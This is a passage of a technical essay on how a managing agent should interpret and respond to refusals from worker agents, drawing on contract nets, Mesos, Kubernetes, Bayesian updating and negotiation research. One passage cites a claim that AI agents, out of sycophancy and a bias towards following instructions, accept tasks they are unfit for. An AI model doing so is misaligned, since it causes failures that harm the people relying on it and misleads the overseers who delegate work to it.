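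The row for unethical requests is harder to defend. Taken literally, it would let a user who understood the violation and accepted liability force the assistant to send the phishing emails. The recipients can't consent to the harm, and neither can workers standing near an industrial robot. If lack of consent is a reason to forbid overrides for the robot, it seems to be a reason to forbid them for the emails too. Whether a manager may give such a task to a different agent is a separate question.

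### Waiting, or loosening the requirements

A reason for refusing a task also affects how long the refusal holds, and a manager that waits needs some idea of how long to wait. Smith pointed out that when an announcement in the contract net draws no bids, repeating it can eventually work if nodes are busy or uninterested, but is pointless if none of them is capable.

A manager in his system starts by simply repeating the announcement. If it still gets no bids, it can ask for the immediate replies BUSY, LOW RANKING and INELIGIBLE, and then act as follows:

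| Reply from every node | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| BUSY | Waits and announces the task again |
| LOW RANKING | Waits and announces the task again, in the hope that the nodes will soon finish the tasks they prefer |
| INELIGIBLE | Loosens the conditions for bidding |

The manager may also do the task itself once it is idle.

Loosening the conditions makes sense only if they were stricter than the task requires. Suppose the supervisor asks for robots that can lift 50 kilograms and all three reply INELIGIBLE. If the crate weighs 20 kilograms, the supervisor can lower the figure and expect a useful bid, but if it weighs 50, a lower figure will attract a robot that drops the crate. Smith also mentions that nodes may lack the data for a task, which the manager can send as it would a missing procedure.

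A different risk of waiting arises after LOW RANKING, because a steady supply of tasks the nodes prefer could delay the declined one indefinitely. This could happen even though the nodes are capable of the task and may not be busy for long. The manager can't necessarily solve this by attaching a high priority number. Smith thought a single number was generally not enough for ranking tasks, because using one means assuming that all nodes agree about what is important.

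These actions apply when all the nodes give the same reply. If R1 replies BUSY, R2 INELIGIBLE and R3 LOW RANKING, the supervisor has to treat each reply as a refusal by one robot. Waiting could bring in R1 or R3, and loosening the conditions could bring in R2. Waiting is the better choice if the conditions reflect what the task needs.

None of the three replies includes a time, so a manager that receives BUSY must guess when to try again. On a busy network, repeated announcements take up the communication channel when no node is free to answer them. Smith therefore preferred to have idle nodes announce their availability when the network was heavily loaded. The manager can then act when a node becomes available, without estimating how long that will take.

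### Expiry times in Apache Mesos

Apache Mesos instead let the party that declined set when its refusal expired. Mesos was a cluster manager, a program that shares a group of machines among several applications, known as frameworks. The project retired in August 2025, according to Apache Attic's *Apache Mesos*, but its documentation and bug reports still show in detail what happens when refusals have expiry times.

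Mesos offered machine capacity rather than tasks. Its central program, the master, might offer a framework two processors on a certain machine, and the framework would accept if it had suitable work. Apache Mesos describes the right to reject offers as a way to satisfy a framework's constraints without telling Mesos what they are. For example, a framework that wanted only machines already storing its data could decline the others without revealing where the data was.

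The example decline message in Apache Mesos' *Scheduler HTTP API* lists the declined offers and sets *refuse_seconds* to 5, but gives no reason. For those five seconds, a filter stopped the master from offering the framework the same resources again. FIPA's *refuse*, by contrast, has a place for a reason but no term for duration. The duration is more useful for deciding when to ask again. If R1 replied "not for 20 minutes", the supervisor could set a timer without knowing whether R1 was busy or charging.

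Choosing the duration was difficult. The default was five seconds, and the Apache Mesos feature request *Make the default decline timeout configurable on the master* noted that many frameworks declined without setting their own value. Their refusals therefore lasted five seconds, whether or not anything would have changed by then.

An Apache bug report shows how short refusal periods can cause harm. Ten frameworks share the spare capacity of one machine, the master makes one offer per second, and each refusal lasts three seconds. Frameworks 1, 2 and 3 decline in turn. By the next second, framework 1's refusal has expired, and the master's fairness rule puts it back at the front of the queue. The offers keep circulating among these three frameworks, and the other seven receive none, even if one of them has work to do.

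If the master makes an offer every *d* seconds and each refusal lasts *D* seconds, the master can reach about *D/d* frameworks before it returns to the first. With *n* frameworks in a fixed order, all of them get a turn only if *D* is at least about *n × d*, which is ten seconds in this example. A supervisor with a fixed order of preference among its robots could likewise keep asking R1 and R2 alternately while R3 stands idle.

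Apache Mesos' *Framework Development Guide* therefore advised developers to decline for a long period, such as an hour. But Apache Aurora's *Aurora does not allow to configure the Mesos offer filter duration* reported that even five seconds could be too long for Aurora, a framework that ran on Mesos. When no other framework wanted the declined resources, Mesos still withheld them from Aurora for the full period. This was a problem in small clusters, which had fewer other machines available, but not in large ones.

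Mesos therefore let a framework whose circumstances had changed end its refusals early by sending a *revive* message, which removed all its filters. A framework with no work could also suppress offers until it had some. The Apache Mesos guide warned against reviving often, because repeatedly clearing every filter has much the same effect as declining for very short periods.

*Revive* doesn't distinguish between reasons for refusing. Suppose R1 has declined crates because of its gripper and everything else because of its battery. If it sent a similar message after recharging, the supervisor would start offering it crates again. A robot with two problems needs to be able to withdraw one refusal without withdrawing the other, so each refusal needs its own identifier or reason.

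An early Apache Mesos bug report, *Filters should be removed when more resources are available*, dealt with offers that changed after a framework declined them. A framework might decline one processor on a machine, and shortly afterwards a task on that machine might finish and free three more. Originally, the framework received no new offer until the filter set by its refusal expired. The developers changed this so that a refusal no longer applied once the machine had more resources available than the rejected offer contained.

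This correction applies the scope rule. If one processor was too little, half a processor would be too little as well, but four might be enough. The refusal covers offers up to the size of the rejected one and leaves larger ones open. But this inference depends on the reason. A framework that declined because the machine didn't store its data would have no use for four processors on that machine either, and the master couldn't distinguish the two cases because the refusal contained no reason. Mesos later let frameworks specify constraints on machine attributes in advance, so the master could avoid some offers they would certainly decline.

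### Retrying after an event in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which also places software on a group of machines, relies more on reasons than on expiry times. Its scheduler checks each machine against the requirements of a waiting program. When a machine fails the check, the scheduler distinguishes between obstacles that it could remove by evicting other programs and those that it couldn't. Evicting a less important program would free some memory, for example, but it wouldn't provide a type of hardware that the machine lacks.

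A supervisor of robots can likewise ask whether it could end the refusal itself. It could free R1 from a routine job by giving that job to R3, but it can't repair R1's gripper by changing the schedule. Whether the supervisor can end a refusal is a separate question from how long the refusal will last. A low battery may keep a robot from working for only half an hour, but no change to the schedule will charge it faster.

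If Kubernetes can't place a program on any machine, it retries when something happens that could remove the obstacle, such as a new machine joining the group. If the program is waiting for special hardware, freeing memory on a machine without that hardware doesn't help.

Expiry times work best when the worker can predict when the obstacle will end. R1 can predict that its job will end at 10:20 and put that time in its refusal. It can't predict when a technician will repair its gripper, so any time it gave would be a guess, and the supervisor should instead wait for a report of the repair. Reports can get lost, so a careful designer would also set a long timer, after which the supervisor checks with R1 whether the gripper is still faulty before offering it another crate.

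## How to read a refusal that gives no reason

An expiry time or an event report helps only if the worker provides one, and many workers provide neither. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011), which covers messages between agents written in the AgentSpeak programming language, includes ready-made plans for answering a request. In one, the worker adopts the goal and reports back when it has achieved it. In another, it tells the manager that it won't adopt the goal. A programmer who wants the worker to give a reason has to write a more elaborate plan. The manager is in much the same position when a worker gives FIPA's constant *true* as its reason, because the manager then has to guess what else the worker would decline.

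To be safe after an unexplained refusal, the supervisor has to avoid everything that any of the possible reasons would rule out. The conservative reading, which assumes the most restrictive possible reason, isn't enough because no single reason is the most restrictive for the whole team. "Busy" or "low battery" would rule out every ordinary job for R1 but wouldn't affect R2, whereas a hazard in aisle 4 would.

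### The argument for the conservative reading

Smith, FIPA and Google don't prescribe this policy, so the following argument is a reconstruction of how a designer might defend it:

1. The manager can't tell which of the possible reasons is true.
2. Each possible reason has its own scope.
3. An offer is certain to be sensible only if it lies outside the scope of every possible reason.
4. The manager should make only offers that are certain to be sensible.

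It follows that the manager should avoid the union of the scopes, meaning everything that at least one possible reason rules out. If the possible reasons are *r₁* to *rₙ*, an offer of task *t* to agent *a* at time *τ* is permissible only if:

```
(t, a, τ) ∉ S(r₁) ∪ S(r₂) ∪ … ∪ S(rₙ)
```

The table applies this test to five offers the supervisor might make after R1 declines the crate. It assumes that nobody repairs the gripper, charges R1 or clears the aisle before 10:20, and that the charger is outside aisle 4. The last column is the sum of the probabilities of the reasons that leave the offer open.

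| Offer | Faulty gripper | Busy until 10:20 | Low battery | Hazard in aisle 4 | Chance the offer is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 scans aisle 2 now | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Open | 0.5 |
| R1 lifts the crate at 10:20 | Blocked | Open | Blocked | Blocked | 0.3 |
| R1 recharges now | Open | Blocked | Open | Open | 0.7 |
| R2 lifts the crate now | Open | Open | Open | Blocked | 0.9 |
| R2 scans aisle 2 now | Open | Open | Open | Open | 1.0 |

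Only the last offer passes. R1 gets no further offer for now, because "busy" and "low battery" each block the scanning, and "busy" also blocks a trip to the charger. At 10:20 the supervisor can assume R1 is no longer busy and send it to recharge. If charging takes half an hour, R1 can start scanning at 10:50. There was an even chance that it could have started at 10:20 without recharging.

The argument does not account for how likely each reason is. A hazard with a probability of 0.1 blocks an offer just as a gripper fault with a probability of 0.4 does. The result is therefore very sensitive to which reasons are on the list. Suppose a designer adds a software fault, with a probability of 0.001, that makes R1 decline everything until somebody reinstalls its program. After one declined crate, the supervisor would have to leave R1 idle until it knew that somebody had done so.

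The list also has no natural end, since FIPA allows a worker to give any proposition it can express as a reason. In practice, the designer has to leave out reasons that seem too unlikely to matter. That is sensible, but the manager is then already accepting a small risk and no longer has the certainty that premise 4 requires.

### Does the manager need a guarantee?

Planning researchers make a similar distinction between certain and possible success. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), which covers agents that plan around what they and others know, calls a policy strong if it will succeed in every situation the planning agent considers possible, and weak if it might succeed but might not. In its example, a father doesn't know which of two post offices has a birthday present. A plan that relies on the first post office is weak because it fails if the present is at the second.

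The conservative reading accepts only the equivalent of strong policies. This standard is right for some tasks, but it is odd for a supervisor to adopt it only after a refusal. When the supervisor first offered R1 the crate, R1 might already have been busy or low on battery. The supervisor made the offer anyway because R1 could decline. If only offers guaranteed to succeed were acceptable, the supervisor should never have made that one. It also couldn't offer the scanning to R2, because R2 might have a low battery too.

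R1's refusal is a good reason to lower the estimated chance that R1 will accept the scanning. As a defender of the conservative reading could point out, R1 was probably fit for work before the refusal, and now the supervisor knows that something is wrong. But this doesn't explain why the supervisor should now require certainty when it accepted less before.

### Can the manager ask?

The first premise holds only as long as the manager can't find out more. In the post office example, the father can phone an employee at the first post office and ask whether the present is there. A sincere answer tells him which post office to visit, so he can make a strong plan. Similarly, the supervisor could ask R1 whether it can scan aisle 2 now. A reliable yes would make the scanning offer safe, even if the supervisor never learns why R1 declined the crate.

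In some designs, agents give a reason when they refuse. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* models agents that plan together by conversation. An agent that rejects a proposal sends a belief that it considers a reason for the rejection, for example that a precondition of the proposed act doesn't hold. The other agent stores that belief and can use it when making its next proposal.

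In *Multi-Agent Planning with Decommitment*, Wickler, Komenda and colleagues (2008) also have agents object in a way that planners can use. Their setting is disaster relief by several agencies that want the same outcome but have no authority over one another. Any agency can suggest a complete plan. The others then add constraints to the activities the plan assigns them, and the agency that suggested the plan must revise it to fit. This repeats until no agency adds a constraint, and the agencies then vote on the remaining plans.

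An objection in this scheme applies to one activity, perhaps only at one time or in certain circumstances, and the agency stays available for everything else. Wickler and colleagues also argue that an agent's advertised capabilities should stay constant, so they shouldn't reflect its current commitments, which change often. Under the same rule, the supervisor would keep R1 on its list of robots that can lift crates even if R1 had been busy when asked. The scheme relies on agents being truthful, which is reasonable to assume among relief agencies with a common goal but less so among competing companies.

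Even a rough label for the reason would help. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI models check before acting when they should. Given a proposed action, the model can act, ask for approval, request a missing fact, or refuse for some other reason. It separates asking for approval from requesting a fact because the two need different fixes, and an evaluator who merged them couldn't tell whether a model lacked permission or information. A designer could likewise let R1 answer "not now" when it is busy or low on battery, "not this task" when its gripper is faulty, and "not there" when there is a hazard. After "not this task", even the conservative reading would let the supervisor offer R1 the scanning.

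The manager may also be able to rule out a reason because the worker would have reported it differently. FIPA's *agree* message can include a condition that must hold before the worker acts, so R1 could agree to lift the crate once it has finished its current job or recharged its battery. If the supervisor knows that R1's software always agrees conditionally in these cases, a bare refusal leaves only the gripper and the hazard as possible reasons. Neither would stop R1 from scanning in aisle 2. The conservative reading rules out far fewer tasks when workers refuse only if they can't agree to a later time.

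Sometimes the manager can't get an answer, for instance because the worker's owner treats its reasons as confidential. Asking also takes time. If asking a question takes as long as making an offer, the supervisor might as well offer R1 the scanning and see whether it accepts.

### What a wrong offer costs

Where the manager doesn't need a guarantee, it can compare the expected values of its options. Let *p* be the probability that the worker can accept the offer, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss if it declines. Compared with leaving the worker idle, the offer is worth:

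```
p × G − (1 − p) × L
```

For the scanning, *p* is 0.5, since R1 can scan if it refused because of the gripper or the hazard. Suppose the scanning is worth 6 and a declined offer loses 1, for the message and a few seconds' wait. The offer's expected value is then 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so the supervisor should make it, even though the conservative reading rules it out.

Now suppose the supervisor has to keep other robots out of aisle 2 until R1 answers, so a declined offer means a loss of 10. The same offer then has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, and the supervisor should not make it. An offer breaks even when the loss equals the gain multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the worker can accept, which here gives a loss of 6.

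The conservative reading is therefore close to the right policy when a wrong offer causes a large loss, and wasteful when a wrong offer uses up only a message. With a loss of 1 and a gain of 6, the offer would be worth making if its chance of success were above 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues use this kind of calculation in a planner that directs emergency responders. When a responder rejects a plan, the planner suggests another. Each responder can reject up to *k* plans at each decision step, and each round with a rejection carries a fixed penalty *C*. The planner weights each plan's value by the estimated probability that everybody will accept it, so it may choose a slightly less efficient plan that people are more likely to follow.

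In their simulation, eight responders had to complete 17 tasks, with *k* set to 3 and *C* to 1. The maximum score was 170, an average of 10 per task. If an accepted offer gained 10 points and a rejected one lost 1 point, an offer would be worth making at any chance of acceptance above 1 in 11, provided nothing better was available. With figures like these, a planner that stopped using a responder after one rejection would give up future tasks worth about 10 points each to avoid losses of 1 point.

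Wu and colleagues compared their planner, which anticipates rejections, with one that ignored possible rejections and replanned after each one. Their planner scored at least 28.3 points more out of 170. They also ran one 30-minute trial of each planner with eight people playing the responders. The players rejected eight plans from the simpler planner and completed 75 per cent of the tasks in 19 minutes. They rejected none from Wu and colleagues' planner and completed 80 per cent in 17 minutes.

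Two trials with different players can't establish much, as the researchers acknowledge. The results support accounting for the effects of refusals when planning, but they don't directly test the conservative reading, because neither planner excluded people who rejected a plan. The model also assumes that once all the responders have used up their rejections, they carry out the next plan anyway. That assumption may suit people who would rather stay with their current partners, but R1 can't lift a crate with a faulty gripper, no matter how many times it has declined.

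The calculation so far assumes that an unfit worker will decline. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that AI agents may be reluctant to reject a request because of sycophancy (a tendency to please whoever is asking) and a bias towards following instructions. Offering such an agent a task it is unfit for may lead to a failed attempt, which is usually worse than a refusal.

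Let *q* be the probability that an unfit worker accepts anyway, and *F* the cost of the failure that follows. The offer is then worth:

```
p × G − (1 − p) × [(1 − q) × L + q × F]
```

Suppose R1 might accept the scanning with a low battery and stop in the middle of aisle 2, causing a loss of 40 because it blocks the other robots. The gain is still 6 and the loss from a refusal is still 1. If *q*, the chance that an unfit R1 accepts, is 0.1, the offer is worth 0.55, but if *q* is 0.2, it is worth −1.4. The supervisor should make the offer only if *q* is less than about 0.13. R1 has just declined the crate, which is some evidence that it declines work it can't do.

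How large *F* can become depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues say a delegating agent should consider, among other features, a task's reversibility and its criticality, meaning how severe the consequences of failure would be. In their example, drafting an email is reversible but sending one to someone outside the organisation is not. A manager could reasonably follow the conservative reading for sending emails or deleting databases, and the expected-value rule for drafting and scanning.

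The designer must also make sure the manager follows whichever rule applies. If the manager is a language model, an ordinary program should probably enforce the rule, because *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that such models differ widely in whether they act on a tool's refusal.

### Caution about the agent and optimism about the task

Another problem with the conservative reading is that it stops the lifting job if the supervisor applies it consistently. Because there may be a hazard in aisle 4, the supervisor can't give the crate to R2 or R3 either.

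The rest of the work could soon stop too. Suppose the supervisor offers the scanning to R2, which also declines without a reason. If the same kinds of reason are possible, R2 might be busy or low on battery, or there might be a hazard in aisle 2. The supervisor now has to leave R2 idle and keep R3 out of both aisles. After two unexplained refusals, no robot is allowed to do either job, even though R3 might be free and both aisles might be safe.

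Many protocols avoid the agent that declined a task but offer the task to others, on the assumption that another agent may accept it. In *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024), a robot auctions a task to other robots, and a busy robot bids a utility of minus infinity. The auctioneer takes this bid to mean that the robot is doing another task and never selects that robot. If a winning robot declines the task, the auctioneer keeps the auction open until some robot accepts.

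The formal model of the contract net in *Verification of Relational Multiagent Systems with Data Types* (2014) makes the same optimistic assumption about a task after a failed attempt. When an agent reports a failure, the task's status returns to "todo", and the manager can run the contract net again. The rule changes only the status and does not record whether the obstacle lay in the agent or in the task. Smith's default of announcing a task for bids after a refused directed award is also optimistic about the task.

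A manager may be justified in assuming the worst about R1 and the best about aisle 4, because the odds differ. R1 has an even chance of being able to accept the scanning, so that offer breaks even when the loss from a wrong offer equals the gain from a right one. For R2 and the crate, the odds are nine to one, so the break-even loss is nine times the gain. If both jobs are worth 6 and a wrong offer loses 10, offering R1 the scanning is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, and offering R2 the crate is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4. A manager that makes only offers with positive expected value would leave R1 idle and send R2 to the crate.

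This depends on what happens if R2 encounters the hazard. If R2 can see a pool of oil from the end of the aisle and turn back, the loss is small. If its sensors can't detect oil and a crash has a value of −100, the offer's expected value is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, and the supervisor should first have somebody check the aisle. Assuming that another worker can do the task is safest when that worker can recognise the obstacle before it does damage.

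The best response also depends on how common each reason for refusal is. In a warehouse with well-maintained robots and frequent spills, a hazard might explain 70 per cent of refusals and each of the other reasons 10 per cent. The probability that R1 can scan aisle 2 would then be 0.8, but the probability that R2 can lift the crate would be only 0.3. The supervisor should therefore give R1 other work and wait to reassign the crate, which is the opposite of what most protocols do.

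In the earlier trials that Wu and colleagues drew on, players rejected a task only when the plan would have split up an existing team or paired them with somebody farther away. The obstacle was the match between the player and the plan. A player who refused was still fit for other tasks, and there was good reason to hope that somebody closer would accept the rejected one.

Caution about an agent that has refused also does more harm when a manager has few others to turn to. In *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026), each agent can contact only its neighbours in a network and has to find tools that other agents own. A neighbour can reject a request, in which case it returns no result. In one of the networks, a ring, every agent has two neighbours. An agent that stopped using a neighbour after one rejection would lose half its connections, and a rejection from the other neighbour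 would cut it off completely, even though both might lead to the tools it needs next.

A narrower rule is to remember which neighbour has declined a request for which tool, and to avoid repeating only that request. Cheng and colleagues write that remembering whom an agent had already asked improved both success and efficiency. In their main results, however, an agent with a record of the neighbours it had contacted and the results they returned succeeded on 5.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent for the same agent without it. The case for the narrower rule therefore depends more on the structure of the network than on this experiment.

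Some systems also assume that an agent that fails may still be able to do the task. In *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a central planner receives failure reports as entries from a fixed list of 13 conditions, each with suggested repairs in order. The first suggestion is to change the instructions, inputs, steps or tools for ten of the conditions, and to switch to another agent for none of the 13. If an agent returns nothing before its deadline, the planner should retry the task with the same agent before trying another.

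That order makes sense for silence, which may come from a program that crashed and would work after a restart. It is less suitable for a bare refusal, because R1 has received the offer and declined it. If the supervisor repeats the offer a second later, it will probably get the same answer.

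## Inferring the reason from what an agent accepts and declines

The supervisor would also learn almost nothing from that answer about why R1 declined, because it would expect the same answer under all four possible reasons. It can learn more by offering a different task that R1 would decline for some of those reasons but not for others.

### Updating on a second answer

Bayes' rule turns such an answer into new probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each reason by the chance that a worker with that reason would give the answer, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

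```
P(r | x) = P(x | r) × P(r) / Σ P(x | r′) × P(r′)
```

Here *r* is a reason, *x* is the worker's answer, and the sum runs over all possible reasons *r′*. Suppose the supervisor offers R1 the scanning task in aisle 2, which R1 will decline only if it is busy or low on battery.

| Reason | Probability before | Chance R1 declines the scanning | If R1 declines | If R1 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
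| Faulty gripper | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Busy until 10:20 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low battery | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hazard in aisle 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If R1 accepts the scanning, the supervisor can find out which of the two remaining reasons is right by offering it a carrying job in aisle 2. That job requires the gripper but not entering aisle 4, so R1 will decline if the gripper is faulty and accept if the problem is the obstacle. The supervisor should offer the job as R1's next task after the scanning, since R1 is now busy. If R1 declines the scanning, the supervisor can offer it a trip to the charger, which R1 would accept if its battery is low and decline if it is busy.

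The zeros in the table are risky because once a reason has a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it, however many lifting jobs R1 goes on to decline. Suppose a robot with a faulty gripper, or one that has seen a hazard, would still decline one scanning job in ten for some unrelated reason. After R1 declines a scanning job, the probability of a faulty gripper is then about 0.07 instead of 0.

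The table also assumes that exactly one reason is true. A robot can have a faulty gripper and a low battery at the same time, and a supervisor that allows for this has to treat each combination as a separate hypothesis. Four reasons give 15 combinations, and ten give 1,023.

Answers from other robots count as evidence too. Suppose R2 can detect hazards and declines one lifting job in five for unrelated reasons. If it also declines the crate, the probability of a hazard in aisle 4 rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. If R3 is similar and declines too, the probability rises to about 0.74. This calculation assumes that the robots' unrelated reasons are independent. If all three robots share a charger that failed overnight, their refusals are much weaker evidence of a hazard in aisle 4.

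### Diagnostic offers

A diagnostic offer is one that a manager makes partly because the answer will show why a worker declined an earlier offer. The supervisor has several to choose from after R1 declines the crate:

| Offer to R1 now | R1 accepts if the reason is | Chance it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Scan aisle 2 | Gripper or hazard | 0.5 |
| Scan aisle 4 | Gripper | 0.4 |
| Recharge | Anything except "busy" | 0.7 |
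| Carry a box in aisle 2 | Hazard | 0.1 |

Scanning aisle 2 is the best choice for narrowing down the reason, because it comes closest to an even split. But the supervisor usually wants to know the reason in order to decide something, and another offer may serve that decision better. The value of an answer is the improvement it makes to the next decision:

```
value of the answer = Σ P(x) × V(x) − V₀
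```

*V₀* is the expected value of the manager's best move without the answer, and *V(x)* is the expected value of its best move after the answer *x*.

In the earlier case, the crate is worth 6 but R2 can't detect oil, so sending R2 straight away has an expected value of −4.6. The supervisor would hold the crate job, so *V₀* is 0. If it first offers R1 the carrying job in aisle 2, there is a 0.9 chance that R1 declines. A refusal would rule out the hazard, and R2 could then safely fetch the crate. R1's answer is therefore worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

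The scanning offer is worth less for this purpose. If R1 declines it, the supervisor can send R2, but if R1 accepts, the probability of a hazard rises to 0.2 and the crate has to wait. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. The offer whose answer is easiest to predict is better here because it isolates the one reason that affects R2.

If R2 can see the oil and turn back with a loss of 1, sending it straight away is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 5.3. Knowing about the hazard in advance would raise this only to 5.4. A diagnostic offer would therefore help only if making it reduced the value by less than 0.1, and the supervisor should probably just send R2. An answer has no value if the supervisor would do the same thing whatever the worker replied. For example, if R2 and R3 have already taken both jobs, the supervisor gains nothing today by finding out why R1 declined.

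A diagnostic offer can also create useless work. If the supervisor invents a carrying job to test R1 and R1 accepts, R1 will do the job unless the supervisor withdraws it. The supervisor can avoid this by testing R1 with jobs that need doing anyway.

### Reasons that no offer can separate

Two reasons are indistinguishable if they would lead an agent to give the same answer to every offer the manager can make. Suppose a robot with a low battery goes to its charger by itself, and R1, if this is its problem, will be fully charged at 10:20. It will then decline everything until 10:20 and accept everything afterwards, just as it would if it were busy until 10:20. Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number after each answer, so their ratio doesn't change. If R1 declines ten more jobs before 10:20, the supervisor will still put "busy" at 0.6 and "low battery" at 0.4.

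If two reasons for R1's refusals predict the same answer to every offer, the manager can plan its offers to R1 without knowing which is true. The reason matters when the manager could do something other than make an offer. For example, a warehouse that loses an hour of R1's time each morning to charging might buy a larger battery, which wouldn't help if R1 were busy with jobs from another manager.

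The jobs the supervisor can offer also change. If the crate is the only job left, R1 will give the same answer whether its gripper is faulty or there is a hazard in aisle 4, so the supervisor can't learn from R1 which reason applies. The supervisor could offer the crate to R2, provided that R2 can detect the hazard. The ambiguity does matter here, because the two reasons have different consequences for R2.

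### The logic of deemed abilities

A manager can't use Bayes' rule without estimating how likely each reason is. A simpler system might record only whether each worker is able to do each type of task. Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, sets out a logic for such records. It is built on three statements about a worker or group *G* and a result φ:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
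| CAN φ | The system deems *G* able to bring about φ |
| CONF φ | The current situation confirms that ability |
| DISC φ | The current situation disconfirms it |

Five rules connect them:

```
CONF φ → CAN φ
DISC φ → ¬CAN φ
CAN φ  → (CAN φ) W (DISC φ)
¬CAN φ → (¬CAN φ) W (CONF φ)
CAN φ  → CONF φ ∨ ((CAN φ) S (CONF φ))
```

*W* means "unless and until" and *S* means "ever since". Under the first two rules, a confirmation establishes an ability and a disconfirmation removes it. Under the next two, the record stays unchanged until there is evidence to the contrary. The last rule requires every recorded ability to have been confirmed at some point. If R1 lifts a crate on Monday, the system treats it as able to lift from then on, even if it lifts nothing for a month.

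Troquard lets the designer decide what counts as a confirmation or disconfirmation, and works through two examples. In the first, a worker that brings about a result confirms its ability, even if it succeeded by accident, and a worker that tries and fails disconfirms it. In the second, a manager supervises the system, and an ability is disconfirmed if the worker agrees to a task and misses the deadline, or if the manager rules that the worker is unable.

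A refusal doesn't count as a disconfirmation in either example. R1 hasn't tried to lift the crate, and in Troquard's logic a task exists only once the manager and the worker have agreed on it, so R1 can't miss a deadline for a task it declined. The supervisor would still consider R1 able to lift, which is right if R1 is busy or low on battery but wrong if its gripper is faulty.

The manager can correct the record by ruling that R1 is unable, but it first has to find out why R1 declined. In Troquard's example of a bookselling service, a client wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and three sellers each list one. The manager orders from the first two, and the second sends an apology instead of a book. The manager enquires and discovers that this seller keeps no stock and buys its copies from the third, which has temporarily stopped trading. The manager now knows that neither the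 second nor the third seller can supply the book for now, which it could not have learned from the apology alone.

A designer could add a rule that counts every refusal as a disconfirmation, but this would do more harm than good. If R1 declined a lifting job because it was busy, the record would list it as unable to lift until it lifted something or the manager ruled that it could. If the supervisor offers lifting jobs only to robots it deems able, R1 would get no chance to lift while it was listed that way. A narrower rule that counts only refusals reporting a faulty gripper would avoid this problem.

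The rule on deadlines has a similar fault. A task stays in force until the worker completes it or the deadline arrives, and the worker has no way to withdraw. A robot that drops a task for something more urgent therefore gets the same record as one that couldn't do it. Troquard acknowledges that a single success or failure is weak evidence and suggests adding numerical thresholds. A threshold would make one missed deadline matter less, but the record still wouldn't show why the robot missed it.

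### Learning from rejected offers in negotiation

Negotiating programs also have to infer what a partner will accept. Researchers call this problem opponent modelling and have worked on it since the late 1990s. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys the methods. Usually, two agents take turns proposing deals until one accepts or time runs out. Each keeps its preferences private, so the other has to learn them from the offers.

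Bayes' rule is the most prominent probabilistic method in the survey. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its partner, such as "cares mostly about price" and "cares mostly about delivery", and updates them after each offer. The number of hypotheses can grow exponentially with the number of issues, as the combinations of R1's faults do. The agent also has to estimate how likely each offer would be under each hypothesis, which can be hard.

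Rejections are harder to interpret in a negotiation than in the warehouse. Each negotiator has a reservation value, the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. A buyer that turns down a price of 80 may be unable to pay it, or may be willing to pay it but hoping for 70. A cooperating robot has less reason to hold out for better terms, so its refusals are better evidence of what it can do.

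*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that learns from rejections as it plays bargaining and negotiation games against unknown opponents. When the game is about a price, the agent keeps a range for the value its opponent places on the deal and narrows it after each hard rejection. For example, if a buyer has offered 60 and firmly rejects 80, its limit probably lies between the two.

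In the agent's bargaining games, the unknown quantity is how fast the opponent loses value by waiting. The agent keeps a weight *wᵢ* for each candidate rate *δᵢ* and updates it whenever the opponent proposes a split:

```
wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp[−(x̂(δᵢ) − x_obs)² / (2σ²)]
```

Here *x̂(δᵢ)* is the share that an opponent with that rate should ask for, *x_obs* is the share it did ask for, and *σ* sets how heavily a mismatch counts. The agent then moves the weights part of the way back towards their earlier values, so that one odd offer can't dominate. If the opponent's demand has stopped falling over several offers, the agent counts the latest offer twice. Both adjustments would suit a supervisor that doesn't fully trust its model of R1, since its estimate would shift only a little after a single refusal but a lot after a run of them.

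Partners also reveal preferences in what they write. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn each remark into a target and a stance, such as "the location" and "prefers". For each hypothesis about the partner's preferences, they multiply the likelihood of the remark by the likelihood of the offer that came with it.

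Their test is a negotiation between six parties about building a sports facility. Of the 720 possible deals, only three are acceptable to everybody. The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method. The table gives the results when every party estimated the others' preferences, but the error shown is only for the estimates made by the party leading the talks.

| Method | Mean squared error | Share of runs in which all six agreed |
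|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimation | – | 0.37 |
| Language model guesses the scores | 163 | 0.32 |
| Bayes' rule, offers only | 189 | 0.56 |
| Bayes' rule, offers and remarks | 159 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from applying Bayes' rule to the offers. Adding the remarks lowered the typical error by only about one point, from 13.7 to 12.6 (the square roots of the figures in the table). It raised the rate of full agreement by six percentage points, but the offers-only method did slightly better at getting agreement from at least five parties, including the two with a veto. The language model's direct guesses were nearly as accurate on average as the best method, yet they led to fewer full agreements than making no explicit estimate. Average error alone is therefore not enough for a manager to judge an estimate. Konishi and colleagues assume that the parties' remarks are broadly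 truthful.

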